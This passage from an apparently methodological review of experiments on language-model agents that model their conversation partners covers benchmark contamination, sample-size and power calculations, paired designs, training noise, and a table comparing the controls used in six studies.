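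Familiarity with the task can hide a real difference between conditions, because a partner model adds little if both players already know the usual solution. It doesn't necessarily create a false difference, since every agent in the experiment uses the same language model. Liu and colleagues also ran a version of the sale in which the partner's cost or budget changed at the start of every episode, and their method still worked well. This makes it less likely that the agent had just memorised a good price.

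SOTOPIA has the same problem, because its scenarios may be in the training data of models released after 2023. New scenarios, like those in the Concordia contest, are the best protection against this.

### How many conversations?

Assume again that goal scores have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2.5 on the scale from 0 to 10, that every conversation is independent, and that experimenters use the usual 5% threshold for significance. To have an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ of 0.5 points between two conditions, the number they need in each is

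$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}=\frac{2\times 7.84\times 6.25}{0.25}=392$$

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from 80% power. The main test in Foresee and Act used 100 conversations per condition, so the smallest difference it could detect with the same power is about 1.0. If the true difference were 0.5, the test would give a significant result only about 29% of the time.

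Comparing full simulation with six other conditions takes six tests, and each could produce a significant result by chance. A simple correction divides the 5% significance threshold by six, which raises the required sample to about 605 conversations per condition, or more than 4,200 for all seven.

Experimenters can reduce this number by pairing conversations. They run each condition in the same scenario, with the same characters and the same partner, and analyse the differences within each pair. Some scenarios are much easier than others, and pairing prevents this from obscuring the effect. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores in a pair, the number of pairs they need is

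$$n_{\text{pairs}}=392\,(1-\rho)$$

If the scores within a pair had a correlation of 0.5, 196 conversations per condition would be enough, and about 79 would be enough if the correlation were 0.8. Pairing helps little when the correlation is near zero, which may happen when conversations in the same scenario develop very differently.

Pairing doesn't make up for having too few scenarios. The 70 tasks in the hard SOTOPIA subset come from only 14 scenarios, so they aren't independent. If the true effect of simulation varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, this variation alone would make it hard to detect an average effect below about 0.6 points with 14 scenarios, however many times the experimenters repeated each one. With 90 scenarios, the limit would be about 0.24 points.

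Training also adds chance variation. When Hwang and colleagues simulated four, six or eight further turns to select training examples, the 3-billion-parameter agent's average score on the hard subset was 4.01, 4.24 and 4.06. With two, three or four messages per mental state, it was 4.01, 3.81 and 4.18. Neither series shows a clear pattern, so changes of 0.2 or more may be mostly noise. ToMAgent's lead of 0.30 over the prompted version of the 7-billion-parameter model isn't much larger. Experimenters who train agents should therefore repeat the training several times, as well as the test conversations.

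### Which controls did the studies use?

The final table applies the seven conditions to six of the main studies. "Partly" means that a study had a similar condition that differed in some important way.

In Akata and colleagues' experiments, the written mental state was only a forecast of the partner's next move. Cross and colleagues compared Hypothetical Minds with PlanReAct, which also reasons before it acts but needs less computation. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, the order-0 agent serves as the direct-action control. Their fixed-order agents resemble two of the rarer controls because each simulates a partner of a particular order, which may or may not match the real partner. However, these agents predict single moves rather than replies to different drafts.

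Liu and colleagues' study has the most complete set of controls, but its agent with extra thinking wasn't matched for tokens, and its agent that wrote down a guess about its partner's private information took part only as an opponent. Foresee and Act simulates the response to a single draft, and ToMAgent simulates replies only to produce training data.

| Study | Direct action | Private reasoning at equal cost | Scored drafts | Written mental state | Full reply simulation | Wrong or shuffled replies | Copy of the partner |
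|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Cross and colleagues (Hypothetical Minds) | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mu and colleagues (adaptive agent) | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Liu and colleagues (opponent simulation) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Zhou and colleagues (Foresee and Act) | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
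| Hwang and colleagues (ToMAgent) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
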